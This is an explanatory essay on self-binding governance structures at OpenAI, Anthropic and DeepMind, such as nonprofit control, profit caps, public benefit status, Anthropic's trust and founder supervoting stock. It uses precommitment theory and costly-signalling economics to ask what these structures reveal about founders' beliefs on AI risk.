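# Self-binding governance structures at AI companies as evidence of what their founders believe about risk

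## What is a self-binding governance structure, and which AI companies have had one?

A self-binding governance structure is a legal or organisational arrangement that a company's founders use to limit what they, their investors or their successors can later do. Three leading developers of artificial intelligence have had such a structure or tried to get one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and capped what its investors could earn in 2019. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the right to choose most of its directors. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, asked Google for more independence but did not get it.

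Founders usually guard their control, but these founders gave some of it up, or tried to, while building a technology they called dangerous. In May 2023 the chief executives of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic listed "fundamental threats to humanity" among the harms that AI might cause when it publicly explained its trust that September.

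Many of the limits did not last, at least in their original form, so the structures alone do not prove that the founders were sincere about the risk. Google ended its talks with DeepMind in 2021. OpenAI dropped its cap on profits in October 2025. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders held 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. The founders may have stopped believing in the danger, the money may have become too large to refuse, or some founders may never have had the power to keep the limits in place. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of company law.

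### Who controls an ordinary company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. The directors, acting together as a board, hire and fire the chief executive, who manages everyone else. Suppose a founder starts with all the shares, at one vote each. The founder picks the board, and the board picks the founder as chief executive. If the company then sells new shares to raise money and the founder's holding falls to 20%, the investors who hold the other 80% can elect a board that dismisses the founder. The default rules allow this without anyone breaking a promise.

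In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors also owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means not putting their own interests first. Shareholders can sue directors who breach these duties, but they rarely succeed by arguing only that a decision was unwise. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* describes the "business judgment rule", under which courts leave a board's decision alone if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly. Shareholders therefore have more power over a board when they vote than when they sue, which is why several of the devices that founders have tried change who elects the directors.

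As Anthropic pointed out in 2023, only a company's stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue its directors. Customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain with the company over prices and terms, but a member of the public who is harmed by its product without ever dealing with the company has to rely on other laws. Anthropic argued that those laws had not caught up with AI.

The AI founders said they worried that managers who were perfectly faithful to shareholders might rush out a system that hurt everybody else. This is nearly the reverse of the main problem in company law. Open Casebook's *The Basics*, an introduction for law students, presents the central difficulty as keeping managers from serving themselves instead of shareholders.

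Founders can do something about this because the rules are mostly defaults that a company's charter, its basic legal document, can change. The charter can create voting shares that pay nothing, non-voting shares that pay, and board seats that only one shareholder may fill. This freedom is also the weak point of every structure in this field, because people who can write a limit into a charter can usually remove it. A limit's strength therefore depends on whose consent is needed to remove it.

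### The devices, and whom each one restrains

The most thorough of these structures is a controlling nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its profits to private owners. If it has the right to appoint a company's directors, a board with a mission has the control that shareholders would normally have. Investors cannot vote the directors out, and an acquirer cannot gain control of the board by buying shares. The structure also restrains the founder. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board.

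A profit cap limits how much money investors can take out, usually as a multiple of what they put in. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives the multiple in OpenAI's old structure as 100, with everything beyond it going to the nonprofit. Under that rule, a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. A cap restrains investors, along with any employees or founders who hold the same kind of stake, but it gives nobody a veto. It works by changing stakeholders' incentives, and does so only when returns get near the cap.

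A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, lists them as the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit written into the company's charter. The PBC form restrains current and future directors and gives them some protection from investors who want profit put first, but how much it compels them to do is a separate question. Anthropic did not think the form was enough by itself, because it lets directors consider the public's interests without making them accountable to the public.

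Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust, which holds property for a stated aim rather than for particular people. The Trust holds Class T stock, which earns nothing but carries the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. This arrangement restrains investors, the founders and the founders' successors, because the chief executive answers to a board that the trustees mostly choose. But Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent.

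An outside oversight board is a panel of people from outside the company who review what it does. Unless a contract or charter gives the panel some power, it can only advise and complain, so it restrains executives only as long as the owner tolerates it. DeepMind set one up in 2016 to review its work with Britain's public health service. Google disbanded that panel in 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, in the same month that it cancelled a separate advisory council on AI after criticism of some of its members. When DeepMind's independence talks with Google collapsed, the job of reviewing DeepMind's work went to a largely internal ethics board, made up mostly of Google executives, according to Singh (2021), *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

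The last device, founder supervoting stock, gives founders far more votes than their share of the company would earn them. It fits this category awkwardly because it restrains investors and would-be acquirers but frees the founder. It is also common, which matters when treating it as evidence of founders' beliefs about risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Many of those companies' founders presumably had no views about existential risk.

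Anthropic's version is a single share of Class F stock, which the co-founders hold together through a company of their own. It carries 50.1% of general votes and no right to any money. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that the aim was to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Their wish for it is understandable, because each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake and by default would lose the votes attached to those shares. Whether Class F counts as self-binding depends on who one thinks needs restraining. It is a safeguard against investors who demand faster releases, but it makes the founders harder to restrain if they are the danger.

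### The structures from 2014 to December 2026

| Dates | Company | Device | Whom it restrains | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | DeepMind | Legal independence from Google; the options included a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style legal form | Google, as acquirer | Never granted; Google ended the talks in April 2021 |
| 2016–2019 | DeepMind | Outside panel reviewing its health work | Executives | Gone; Google disbanded it |
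| From 2015 | OpenAI | Controlling nonprofit, with a for-profit company under it from 2019 | Founders, investors, successors, acquirers | In force, in altered form |
| 2019–2025 | OpenAI | Profit cap | Investors, and staff with a stake | Gone since October 2025 |
| From 2025 | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Directors | In force |
| By 2023 | Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Directors | In force |
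| From 2023 (a first version dates from 2021) | Anthropic | Purpose trust with Class T stock | Founders, investors, successors, acquirers | In force; elects four of seven directors |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Founder supervoting stock (Class F) | Public shareholders, acquirers | In force; 50.1% of general votes |

Anthropic's Trust is a partial exception to the steady retreat that the table seems to show. In 2023 it had the right to elect only part of the board, and it has since reached its full strength, as its designers intended, and elects the majority. But the founders acquired a counterweight to it within the same few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and the employees, acting together, overrule the Trust, and expects the founders largely to run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

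OpenAI's case is just as mixed. In October 2025 it carried out what it calls a recapitalisation, in which holders of capped interests swapped them for ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim to everything above the cap for a 26% stake. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued that stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, says that only the Foundation can appoint those directors, but that it is not the only party that can fire them.

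The Foundation's power over the company looks stronger on paper than before in one respect. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt the release of an AI model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. But the Foundation and the company started under the new structure with almost the same people on both boards, and directors may find it hard to check a business they are also running. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano had been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust, which suggests that few people are available for this kind of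 work.

More change may be coming, since OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 for its own possible stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

### What the structures leave open

Directors may have a right on paper that they can't use under pressure, as OpenAI's directors found out in those four days of 2023. Sometimes the written rules are also unclear. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that the board decides whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes that decision first, and the safety committee has to step in if it disagrees.

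Adopting a self-binding structure is weak evidence of what a founder believes about risk unless we also know what the founder gave up and gained by it. A founder might accept a limit because they fear what an investor, a successor or their own future self would do with the technology. But the same limit might also attract idealistic recruits or limit investors' influence, and a founder who thought AI harmless would get those benefits too.

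Changed beliefs, changed incentives or a loss of bargaining power could each explain why a limit loosens or disappears. DeepMind illustrates the last of these. Google had paid more than $500 million for the laboratory and was still covering its losses when DeepMind's managers asked for a structure that, by Singh's account, made no financial sense for Google. Google's refusal is good evidence of what Google wanted, but poor evidence that DeepMind's founders had changed their minds.

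## Why would a founder limit their own future power?

A founder who fears a technology can resolve to be careful with it. Giving up power as well makes sense only if the founder doubts that the resolution will last, or distrusts the other people who will have a say. Economists and philosophers who write about people who doubt their own resolutions often return to the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens.

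A precommitment, or Ulysses contract, is an arrangement in which a person restricts their own future choices because they expect to choose badly later. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, and survive. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to add more rope if he begs them to let him go. The rope keeps him from steering, and his earlier order overrides his later pleas. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), an essay on New Year's resolutions and alarm clocks, with this passage.

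### Predicting one's own bad decision

It may seem odd that anyone could foresee a bad decision and still make it. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed how this can happen to someone who learns nothing new and makes no mistakes. Strotz, an economist, imagined a person planning how much to consume over time. At date τ, the person values a plan at

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

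where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it brings at that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. As τ moves forward, the weights move with it. Strotz proved that the person can count on keeping to the original plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ, meaning that each extra year of distance shrinks the weight by the same proportion. If nearby pleasures get more weight than that, the plan that looked best last year will generally not look best now.

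Suppose a founder is considering a launch five years away that would bring a gain of 10 on the day and a harm of 15 a year later, in whatever units the founder cares about. The founder gives a weight of 0.30 to things five years off and 0.28 to things six years off. Today the gain counts for 3.0 and the harm for 4.2, so the founder would reject the launch. Five years later, the gain is immediate and has a weight of 1, while the harm is still a year away and has a weight of 0.5. The gain now counts for 10 and the harm for 7.5, so the founder approves. If the weights had fallen by a steady 10% a year, the founder would have rejected the launch on both dates.

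Impatience is only one reason a founder might depart from an earlier plan. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists passion and changes of preference alongside time-inconsistency, the problem Strotz described. For the founder of an AI company, a change of judgement seems at least as likely as impatience. By launch, the founder has employees whose savings are in the company's shares and a rival about to release something similar. Their estimate of the harm may drift from 15 to 8 for reasons that have little to do with evidence, and they will probably believe they have learned something.

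Strotz thought that a person who sees this coming has two options. They can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their future self. Or they can plan consistently, choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. For our founder, consistent planning might mean never raising the money that will make a refusal so expensive, or never starting the company. Critics who think the AI founders should have stayed out of the business are in effect recommending consistent planning.

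### When it is rational to bind oneself

Precommitment is rational for a founder if they expect their views to change, their present view should prevail over the later one, the constraint will hold, and its benefit is worth the lost flexibility.

People have reason to bind themselves against a future preference only if they don't want to act on it. In his two lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling contrasted a traveller who wants to watch tonight's film and makes sure the hotel room has a television with one who knows they will want to watch it and so asks for a room without one. Only the second traveller is trying to defeat a later preference. Similarly, a founder who expects to become more commercial with age and doesn't mind has no reason to guard against that change.

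Explaining why the earlier preference should win is much harder. Schelling remembered an early film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down, against his pleas, while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. At first Schelling thought this was an easy case, since Ahab would surely be grateful later. Then he began to distrust his own confidence, because he wasn't the one about to be burned. His 1980 essay gives a more ordinary example. As a boy who dreamed of polar exploration, he resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision every evening while he was warm, then woke up cold in the night and cursed himself for it. A founder who renounces power over a fortune that doesn't exist yet is in much the same position as the boy before he got cold.

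Schelling reports in a footnote Elster's suggestion that one self usually plans ahead while the other is absorbed in the moment, and that the planner has the better claim. This works for Ulysses but not for a chief executive, who is still planning ahead at the moment of temptation. Strotz's rule of thumb is more useful here. He was willing to trust people's decisions about their own future as long as none of the dates involved was close. By that standard, the early founder has the better claim because the money is further away.

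The constraint also has to survive the founder's later attempts to escape it. Strotz pointed out that people who precommit should expect to regret it, at least for a while, since otherwise they would not have needed to precommit. So a founder who later fights the structure they built is doing what they would have predicted if they sincerely meant to bind themselves.

A limit can also block good decisions. Strotz argued that people don't precommit far more often because they are uncertain what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they value keeping their options open. For example, a founder might see a 10% chance of one day approving a launch that would do 100 units of harm, and a 30% chance that the same limit would block a launch that would do 20 units of good. On average, the limit prevents 10 units of harm and gives up 6 units of good, so it is worth having. If the founder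 thinks the harm would be only 30 units, the limit prevents an average of 3, and they should keep their freedom unless the limit brings them some other benefit.

### A promise, a board and a trust

The founder in the example could privately promise not to launch the model if it fails its safety tests. Schelling explained why courts would not enforce this promise. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so founders who make promises to themselves can release themselves whenever they want. Promising a co-founder adds a witness, but the co-founder also stands to gain from the launch. A public promise adds some embarrassment if the founder breaks it, which is a penalty in Strotz's sense, though probably a small one compared with several billion dollars.

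A board with the power to refuse a launch is a real obstacle, because someone other than the founder has to agree. But a founder who still holds most of the votes can replace the directors. Doing so takes time and may cause a public row, and the delay offers some protection. Schelling described waiting periods as a defence against an impulsive self who is in control long enough to act but not long enough to outlast the wait. A waiting period does little against a founder who has wanted the launch for two years. If the founder has sold most of the votes to investors, those investors can remove the directors and may want the launch even more than the founder does.

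A founder who sets up an irrevocable trust gives the shares that elect the directors to trustees who own no part of the company, and keeps no right to take them back. Schelling noticed that courts won't enforce a bare promise to make a gift, but someone who has already given a gift usually can't recover it by saying they were carried away. A founder who wants to be unable to change their mind should therefore give the power away while they still want to, rather than promise to do so later. When a launch decision comes up, the founder can still argue with the trustees, resign, or threaten to leave and take the staff along, but can't get the votes back by doing so.

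Even so, Strotz was uneasy about this device. He asked what we should think when the maker of an irrevocable trust tries to revoke it, and at which date the maker's wishes should count. He had no answer, because he thought a person over time was a series of people, with no neutral way to weigh one against another.

### Binding oneself and binding other people

Writers on constitutions have long been drawn to the story of Ulysses. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who observed that kings instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law, as Ulysses told his crew to ignore his orders to untie him. On this view, a nation adopts a constitution to bind itself in advance against its own future folly.

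Elster wrote about self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but later changed his mind about constitutions. In the preface to his 2000 book, he credited a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that nobody in politics tries to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He added that Ulysses had himself tied up but also put wax in his rowers' ears.

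The limits a founder sets at a company can bind at least four parties: the founder's own later self, co-founders, investors and successors. A limit is a Ulysses contract in the strict sense only if it blocks a later choice by the same person who accepted it.

Limits that co-founders agree among themselves usually don't show that any of them doubts their own future judgement. Seven founders might each trust their own judgement completely, worry only about their colleagues, and accept a restriction because the other six do. They can also usually cancel the agreement together.

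Investors are a simpler case. A founder who sells shares with capped returns or no votes is setting terms that buyers can accept or refuse. The founder may have to accept a lower price, but ends up with more freedom to act. Successors can't refuse the terms set for them. A founder who writes rules for whoever runs the company in twenty years is like a generation drafting a constitution for its grandchildren, and may have complete confidence in themselves.

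In practice, one governance device often constrains several groups, so a useful test is whether it could stop a founder who stayed in charge and changed their mind. OpenAI's nonprofit board could, at least formally, and in November 2023 it did so for four days. Anthropic's Class F share couldn't, because it gives the co-founders more votes. In Elster's terms, it binds others but not the founders themselves.

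Even a limit that does restrain the founder may have been someone else's idea. Schelling's greatest worry about enforceable self-restraint was that employers, judges or spouses would start to demand it, and that people would then accept it "voluntarily". A founder who needs to recruit cautious researchers may agree to a powerful board because the researchers insist on one. The documents would look the same if the founder feared their own future judgement, which is one reason why a constraint is hard to interpret as evidence of what a founder believes.

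### Objections, and the price of an escape clause

A founder may know more later than when writing the rules. Schelling gave the example of a smoker who arranges a penalty for smoking before somebody develops harmless tobacco. Strotz trusted people's long-range decisions only if they knew the future facts, and a founder writing rules in 2021 for the models of 2026 knew almost none of them. The best reply to this objection is to fix in advance only who will decide. Trustees or independent directors, who don't share the founder's stake in the answer, can then consider new evidence when it arrives. This helps only if they can get the evidence, most of which will come from managers who want to launch the model.

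Another difficulty is that founders may control whatever is meant to bind them. *Parchment and Politics*, a *Harvard Law Review* article on constitutions, asks what could hold powerful people to rules that go against their immediate interests, as the ropes held Ulysses to the mast. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* points out that Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew before he ordered them to tie him up. A founder who owns every share is closer to that position than a nation is, which makes a binding structure easier to set up but also easier to undo, because employees may keep obeying the founder after the founder has changed their mind. At OpenAI, employees helped to bring Altman back after the board removed him.

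A constraint can work without being unbreakable, as long as the founder would lose more by breaking it than they would gain from the launch, but the launch may be worth a great deal. Schelling also noted that a vow needs someone with an interest in enforcing it. A lender will pursue a borrower unprompted, whereas trustees with no money at stake have to be willing to confront the founder for the sake of the mission.

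Rigid rules can also go wrong in cases nobody foresaw. Schelling imagined people who had asked the authorities to take away their driving licences and then needed to drive in an emergency. For a company, the emergency might be a security flaw that only the forbidden model can find in time. The usual remedy is an escape clause, which trades some commitment for some flexibility. As the earlier numbers show, that trade can help or hurt.

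When no one could waive the limit, it prevented losses of 10 and gave up gains of 6, for a net benefit of 4. Suppose trustees can waive it, and they let through two-thirds of the good launches and a fifth of the bad ones. The limit then prevents losses of 8 and gives up gains of 2, so the net benefit rises to 6. But if the founder can persuade the trustees often enough that half of the bad launches get through, the limit prevents losses of only 5, and the net benefit falls to 3, which is less than the founder would get without the waiver.

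How much flexibility a founder should keep also depends on which mistakes are reversible. A board can approve next year what it refused this year, but nobody can undo a catastrophe, so a founder who expects one should accept a fairly strict rule. The founder might answer that a less careful rival will launch in the meantime, which would make waiting dangerous too.

Schelling saw that any exit from a self-imposed commitment would need a procedure that people couldn't abuse. A long delay helps against panic, and requiring several independent parties to consent helps against persuasion. Who controls the exit matters most. Under the failsafe provisions of Anthropic's Trust, stockholders control it, and they are among the people with the most to gain from a profitable launch.

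## When does a constraint show what its founder believes?

Outsiders can't see what a founder believes about risk, so they have to infer it from the limits the founder accepted. Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, whose ability they can't observe before hiring them. Many look at education instead, and the economist Michael Spence worked out when that makes sense.

A costly signal is an act that reveals a belief or trait because it would not be worth its cost to someone without that belief or trait. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones 0.5, and it makes neither group more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less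 productive worker who got 1.5 units would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would have without studying. A more productive worker who did so would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they are better off studying. Employers then find that the educated workers they hired are worth 2, and keep paying them that.

Economists call this a separating equilibrium. Different types of people choose different actions, so an observer can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, every type chooses the same action, and the observer learns nothing. Spence's model allows that too. Suppose half the workers are of each type. Employers pay the average, 1.5, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and only 1 to anyone without it. The less productive workers net 1.1 by studying and the more productive net 1.3, so they all study. Employers then learn nothing from the credential, even though every worker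 made a real sacrifice to earn it.

*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' guide to the work behind Spence's Nobel prize, states that signalling can succeed only if its cost differs enough between senders. An AI founder's sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of what the founder believes about risk unless an unworried founder would have refused to make it.

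Spence also noted that job applicants need not think of themselves as signalling. They study because it leads to better pay, and employers learn about them from it anyway. Likewise, a founder who accepts a constraint for private reasons, without meaning to signal anything, still gives outsiders evidence of what they believe.

Sometimes no useful signal is available. Spence gave an example in which workers could buy only one unit of education or three. Three units would cost the better workers more than the extra pay, and one unit wouldn't distinguish them from other workers. A sincere founder could face the same problem if anybody would adopt the legal forms that require giving up little, and the forms that require giving up more would scare off every investor.

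### A threshold for accepting a limit

Spence's reasoning applies to founders with a small change. A limit on the company may take the same amount of money and freedom from a worried founder as from an unworried one, but the worried founder gets some safety in return. The rule below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Let p be the founder's probability of a catastrophe, V the loss they attach to it, and r the share of the risk that they think the limit removes. Let c be what the limit costs them, and b its side benefit, meaning whatever they gain from it regardless of their views on risk. The founder accepts the limit if

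p·r·V + b > c

which means that p has to be above a threshold:

p* = (c − b) / (rV)

If c = 10, b = 4 and rV = 100, the threshold is 6%, so a founder accepts the limit if and only if they put the chance of catastrophe above 6%. But if the side benefit b rises to 12, even a founder with p = 0 accepts the limit, so accepting it no longer shows what a founder believes about the risk.

An observer who knows c and b still has to guess V and r. A founder who cares a hundred times as much about the catastrophe has rV = 10,000 and will accept the same limit at a probability of 0.06%. So accepting a limit can show that a founder took the danger seriously without showing that they thought it likely. A founder who thinks the limit would remove only a tenth as much risk has rV = 10 and a threshold of 60%, so they could be very frightened and still refuse the limit.

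A profit cap raises another problem because its expected cost depends on what the founder thinks AI can do. Founders who expect AI to transform the economy may expect to reach the cap, while founders who expect a decent software business will think they are giving up almost nothing. In Spence's model, a signal must cost less for the people it identifies. But a profit cap has the lowest expected cost for founders who doubt that AI will be powerful, and they presumably have the least reason to fear it. A cap is therefore good evidence of worry only alongside evidence that the founder expected to make a fortune.

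### From the threshold to a likelihood ratio

Founders vary more than the threshold implies. Some need recruits badly and others don't, so a given limit will attract some unworried founders and put off some worried ones. Suppose the side benefit is spread evenly between 0 and 20 across founders, and a founder loses 14 by accepting the limit. An unworried founder accepts only if the side benefit is above 14, so 30% of them accept. A worried founder with p = 6% and rV = 100 values the extra safety at 6, so needs a side benefit above 8, and 60% of them accept.

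The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 60/30, or 2, so the observation is some evidence that the founder was worried, but far from proof. Someone who began with even odds should move to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%.

Suppose 30% of worried founders and 3% of unworried ones would accept a harsher limit. The ratio is 10, so if the odds that a founder is worried start out even, accepting the limit raises them to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. Most worried founders would refuse this limit, but accepting it is much stronger evidence of worry than accepting the milder one.

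Refusals are less informative. A worried founder is 40/70 as likely as an unworried one to turn down the mild limit, so a refusal lowers a 50% chance that the founder is worried to about 36%. Turning down the harsh limit lowers it only to about 42%. The lack of anything like Anthropic's Trust at an AI company is therefore weak evidence about its founders' beliefs.

Multiplying the ratios for several limits at the same company would also be a mistake, because the limits are not independent evidence. Two limits that each have a ratio of 2 give a combined ratio of 4 only if, among founders with the same beliefs, accepting one limit doesn't make accepting the other more likely. OpenAI's founders used a nonprofit to attract idealists before they adopted a profit cap, and a founder who wants to attract idealists has the same reason to adopt both.

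All these rates are guesses and will probably stay guesses. Employers in Spence's model hire many people, find out how productive each one is, and correct their beliefs. But only a handful of founders have built leading AI companies, and nobody can check afterwards what they privately believed. The ratio is most sensitive to the guess about unworried founders. If 10% of them rather than 3% would accept the harsh limit, the ratio drops from 10 to 3. That guess depends mostly on how large the side benefits are.

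### What founders gain whatever they believe

Spence noted in a footnote that education might also be enjoyable or bring status, and said these side benefits should be added to the wage. For AI founders who adopt constraints, such benefits may matter as much as anything in his main text.

Easier recruiting is probably the biggest business benefit of a constraint such as nonprofit status. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, write that OpenAI's mission drew leading researchers away from Google and Facebook, which paid more. People will often work for less if they trust that their effort serves a purpose they share, and a nonprofit makes this easier to believe because it can't pay its profits out to owners. If fifty researchers each accept $200,000 a year less than a rival offers, the founder saves $10 million a year, whether or not the founder worries about extinction.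 A clear purpose may also improve financial performance. Hwang and Lund cite a study by Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which found that firms whose staff saw a clear purpose had better accounting and stock market results.

Still, safety-minded staff have drawbacks for a founder who doesn't share their worries. They object to launches, and they may leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI when they thought it had become too commercial. An unworried founder who anticipated this would value such recruits somewhat less than a worried one would, so the signal still gives a little information about what the founder believes.

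Founders also gain from reassuring the public and regulators. In 2023 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed them keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, but the average was 53%. Companies evidently saw some value in making the promises even when they would disclose little evidence of keeping them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes a similar equilibrium, in which visible signs of responsibility are easier to produce than real work on reducing harm, so firms supply the signs. A signal can also lose value as more people use it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats a signal's meaning as emerging from how a community uses it. If every new AI company became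 a public benefit corporation, outsiders would notice only the ones that didn't, and founders would adopt the form to avoid looking careless.

A third reason to accept a limit is to keep control from investors. When Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, it got no formal power over the nonprofit board. A founder who merely dislikes interference would welcome that, but supervoting stock would suit such a founder better. Mark Zuckerberg uses it to control the outcome of every shareholder vote at Meta. A nonprofit board keeps investors out, but it can also fire the founder. A wish for control therefore explains OpenAI's structure rather badly, though it explains Anthropic's Class F share rather well.

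Nonprofit status may also earn customers' trust. Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits do well where buyers can't judge what they are getting, as with nursing homes and day care. He called this problem "contract failure". Managers who can't pass profits to shareholders have less reason to cheat, so buyers feel safer. Users of an AI model can't inspect its safety, so this looks like a clear case of contract failure.

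Hwang and Lund doubt that the theory explains much. Nonprofits also control companies that make beer and furniture, which customers can judge for themselves, and people choosing a hospital seem to care more about its location, its doctors and whether it takes their insurance. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. If customers ignore legal form, the side benefit b is small, and choosing a nonprofit is better evidence about the founder. But b is large if customers trust nonprofits more than they should, and the form may then attract founders who are mainly after money. Albert Choi, whom Hwang and Lund cite, modelled how that could happen.

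Bénabou and Tirole (2006) model a more general version of the problem in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*. People do good deeds from a mixture of conviction, material reward and concern for reputation, and observers see only the deed. Adding a reward makes observers doubt the motive, and so does adding publicity, because the person may have acted for the recognition. They also cite work by Jerker Denrell showing that side benefits can destroy a separating equilibrium that would otherwise exist, as happened in the threshold example when b rose from 4 to 12.

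Bénabou and Tirole observe that people admire anonymous donations most, and that such donations are typically less than 1% of the total. By the same reasoning, limits that a founder set up well before publicizing them are somewhat stronger evidence of what the founder believes. Anthropic had a first version of its Trust in 2021 and explained it publicly in 2023, so public approval was probably not the main motive. But the company may still have wanted to impress recruits and early investors, who could have heard about the Trust in private.

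### Five questions to ask of any structure

The formula needs numbers that nobody has. These questions are easier to answer, and they bear on the same quantities.

1. What did the limit cost when the founder adopted it? The cost that counts is the one the founder expected at the time, since giving up a share of a company that later becomes enormous may have felt cheap. The timing of the cost matters as well. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* in 2023, in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (who was then on OpenAI's board) sorted costly signals into four kinds. People who "tie their hands" make a public commitment and pay mainly if they break it. Sunk costs come at the start, instalment costs come later, and the sender can recover reducible costs over time. A founder who has already given away votes has paid something. A founder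 who has announced a policy may never have to.

2. Who can undo it? If the founder can, the limit is close to a promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI companies revise their voluntary safety commitments unilaterally, so a founder who makes one gives up little. If only investors can undo the limit, it may protect the public poorly and still be decent evidence about the founder, who has lost the power to change it alone. The stockholders' failsafe over Anthropic's Trust, which Hwang and Lund criticise, is a good reason to doubt that the Trust will last, and a weaker reason to doubt that the founders meant it.

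3. Who can enforce it? A founder who expects no enforcement expects no cost, and c falls towards zero. At a public benefit corporation, enforcement falls to the shareholders alone, as Hwang and Lund point out, and they often profit when the company strays from its stated benefit. Outside the company there is even less. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds no forum in which AI laboratories must justify their safety decisions, and no external body that takes over if a laboratory's own governance fails.

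4. Are its terms public? Unpublished terms can include an exit that makes the limit nearly free. In the study of the White House commitments, companies scored an average of 17% on protecting their model weights, the files that hold a trained model, and 11 of the 16 got zero. Because the scores depend on what companies disclosed, a zero could mean poor security or just silence, and an outsider can't tell which. The same study recommends that companies disclose how they keep their commitments in a form that others can verify.

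5. Has it ever stopped anything? A refused launch or a dismissed executive shows that the limit had force. It shows less about why the founder accepted it years earlier, and the people using the power may have had mixed motives of their own. Hwang and Lund attribute the dismissal of Altman in 2023 largely to personal conflicts, where most of the press saw a fight over safety. A limit that has never stopped anything is harder to read. Perhaps it is empty, or perhaps managers don't propose what they know the board would refuse.

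The first two questions are the most important for judging what a founder believed. The other three help show whether the founder could have expected the limit to matter. A structure can do well on one question and badly on another, and there is no obvious way to combine the answers into a score.

### Which danger the founder had in mind

Even a limit that only a worried founder would accept doesn't show what the founder was worried about. Spence similarly noted that education may be easier for people with one kind of ability but not another, so the same degree can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. In the threshold formula, p is the probability of whichever catastrophe the founder thinks the limit would help prevent.

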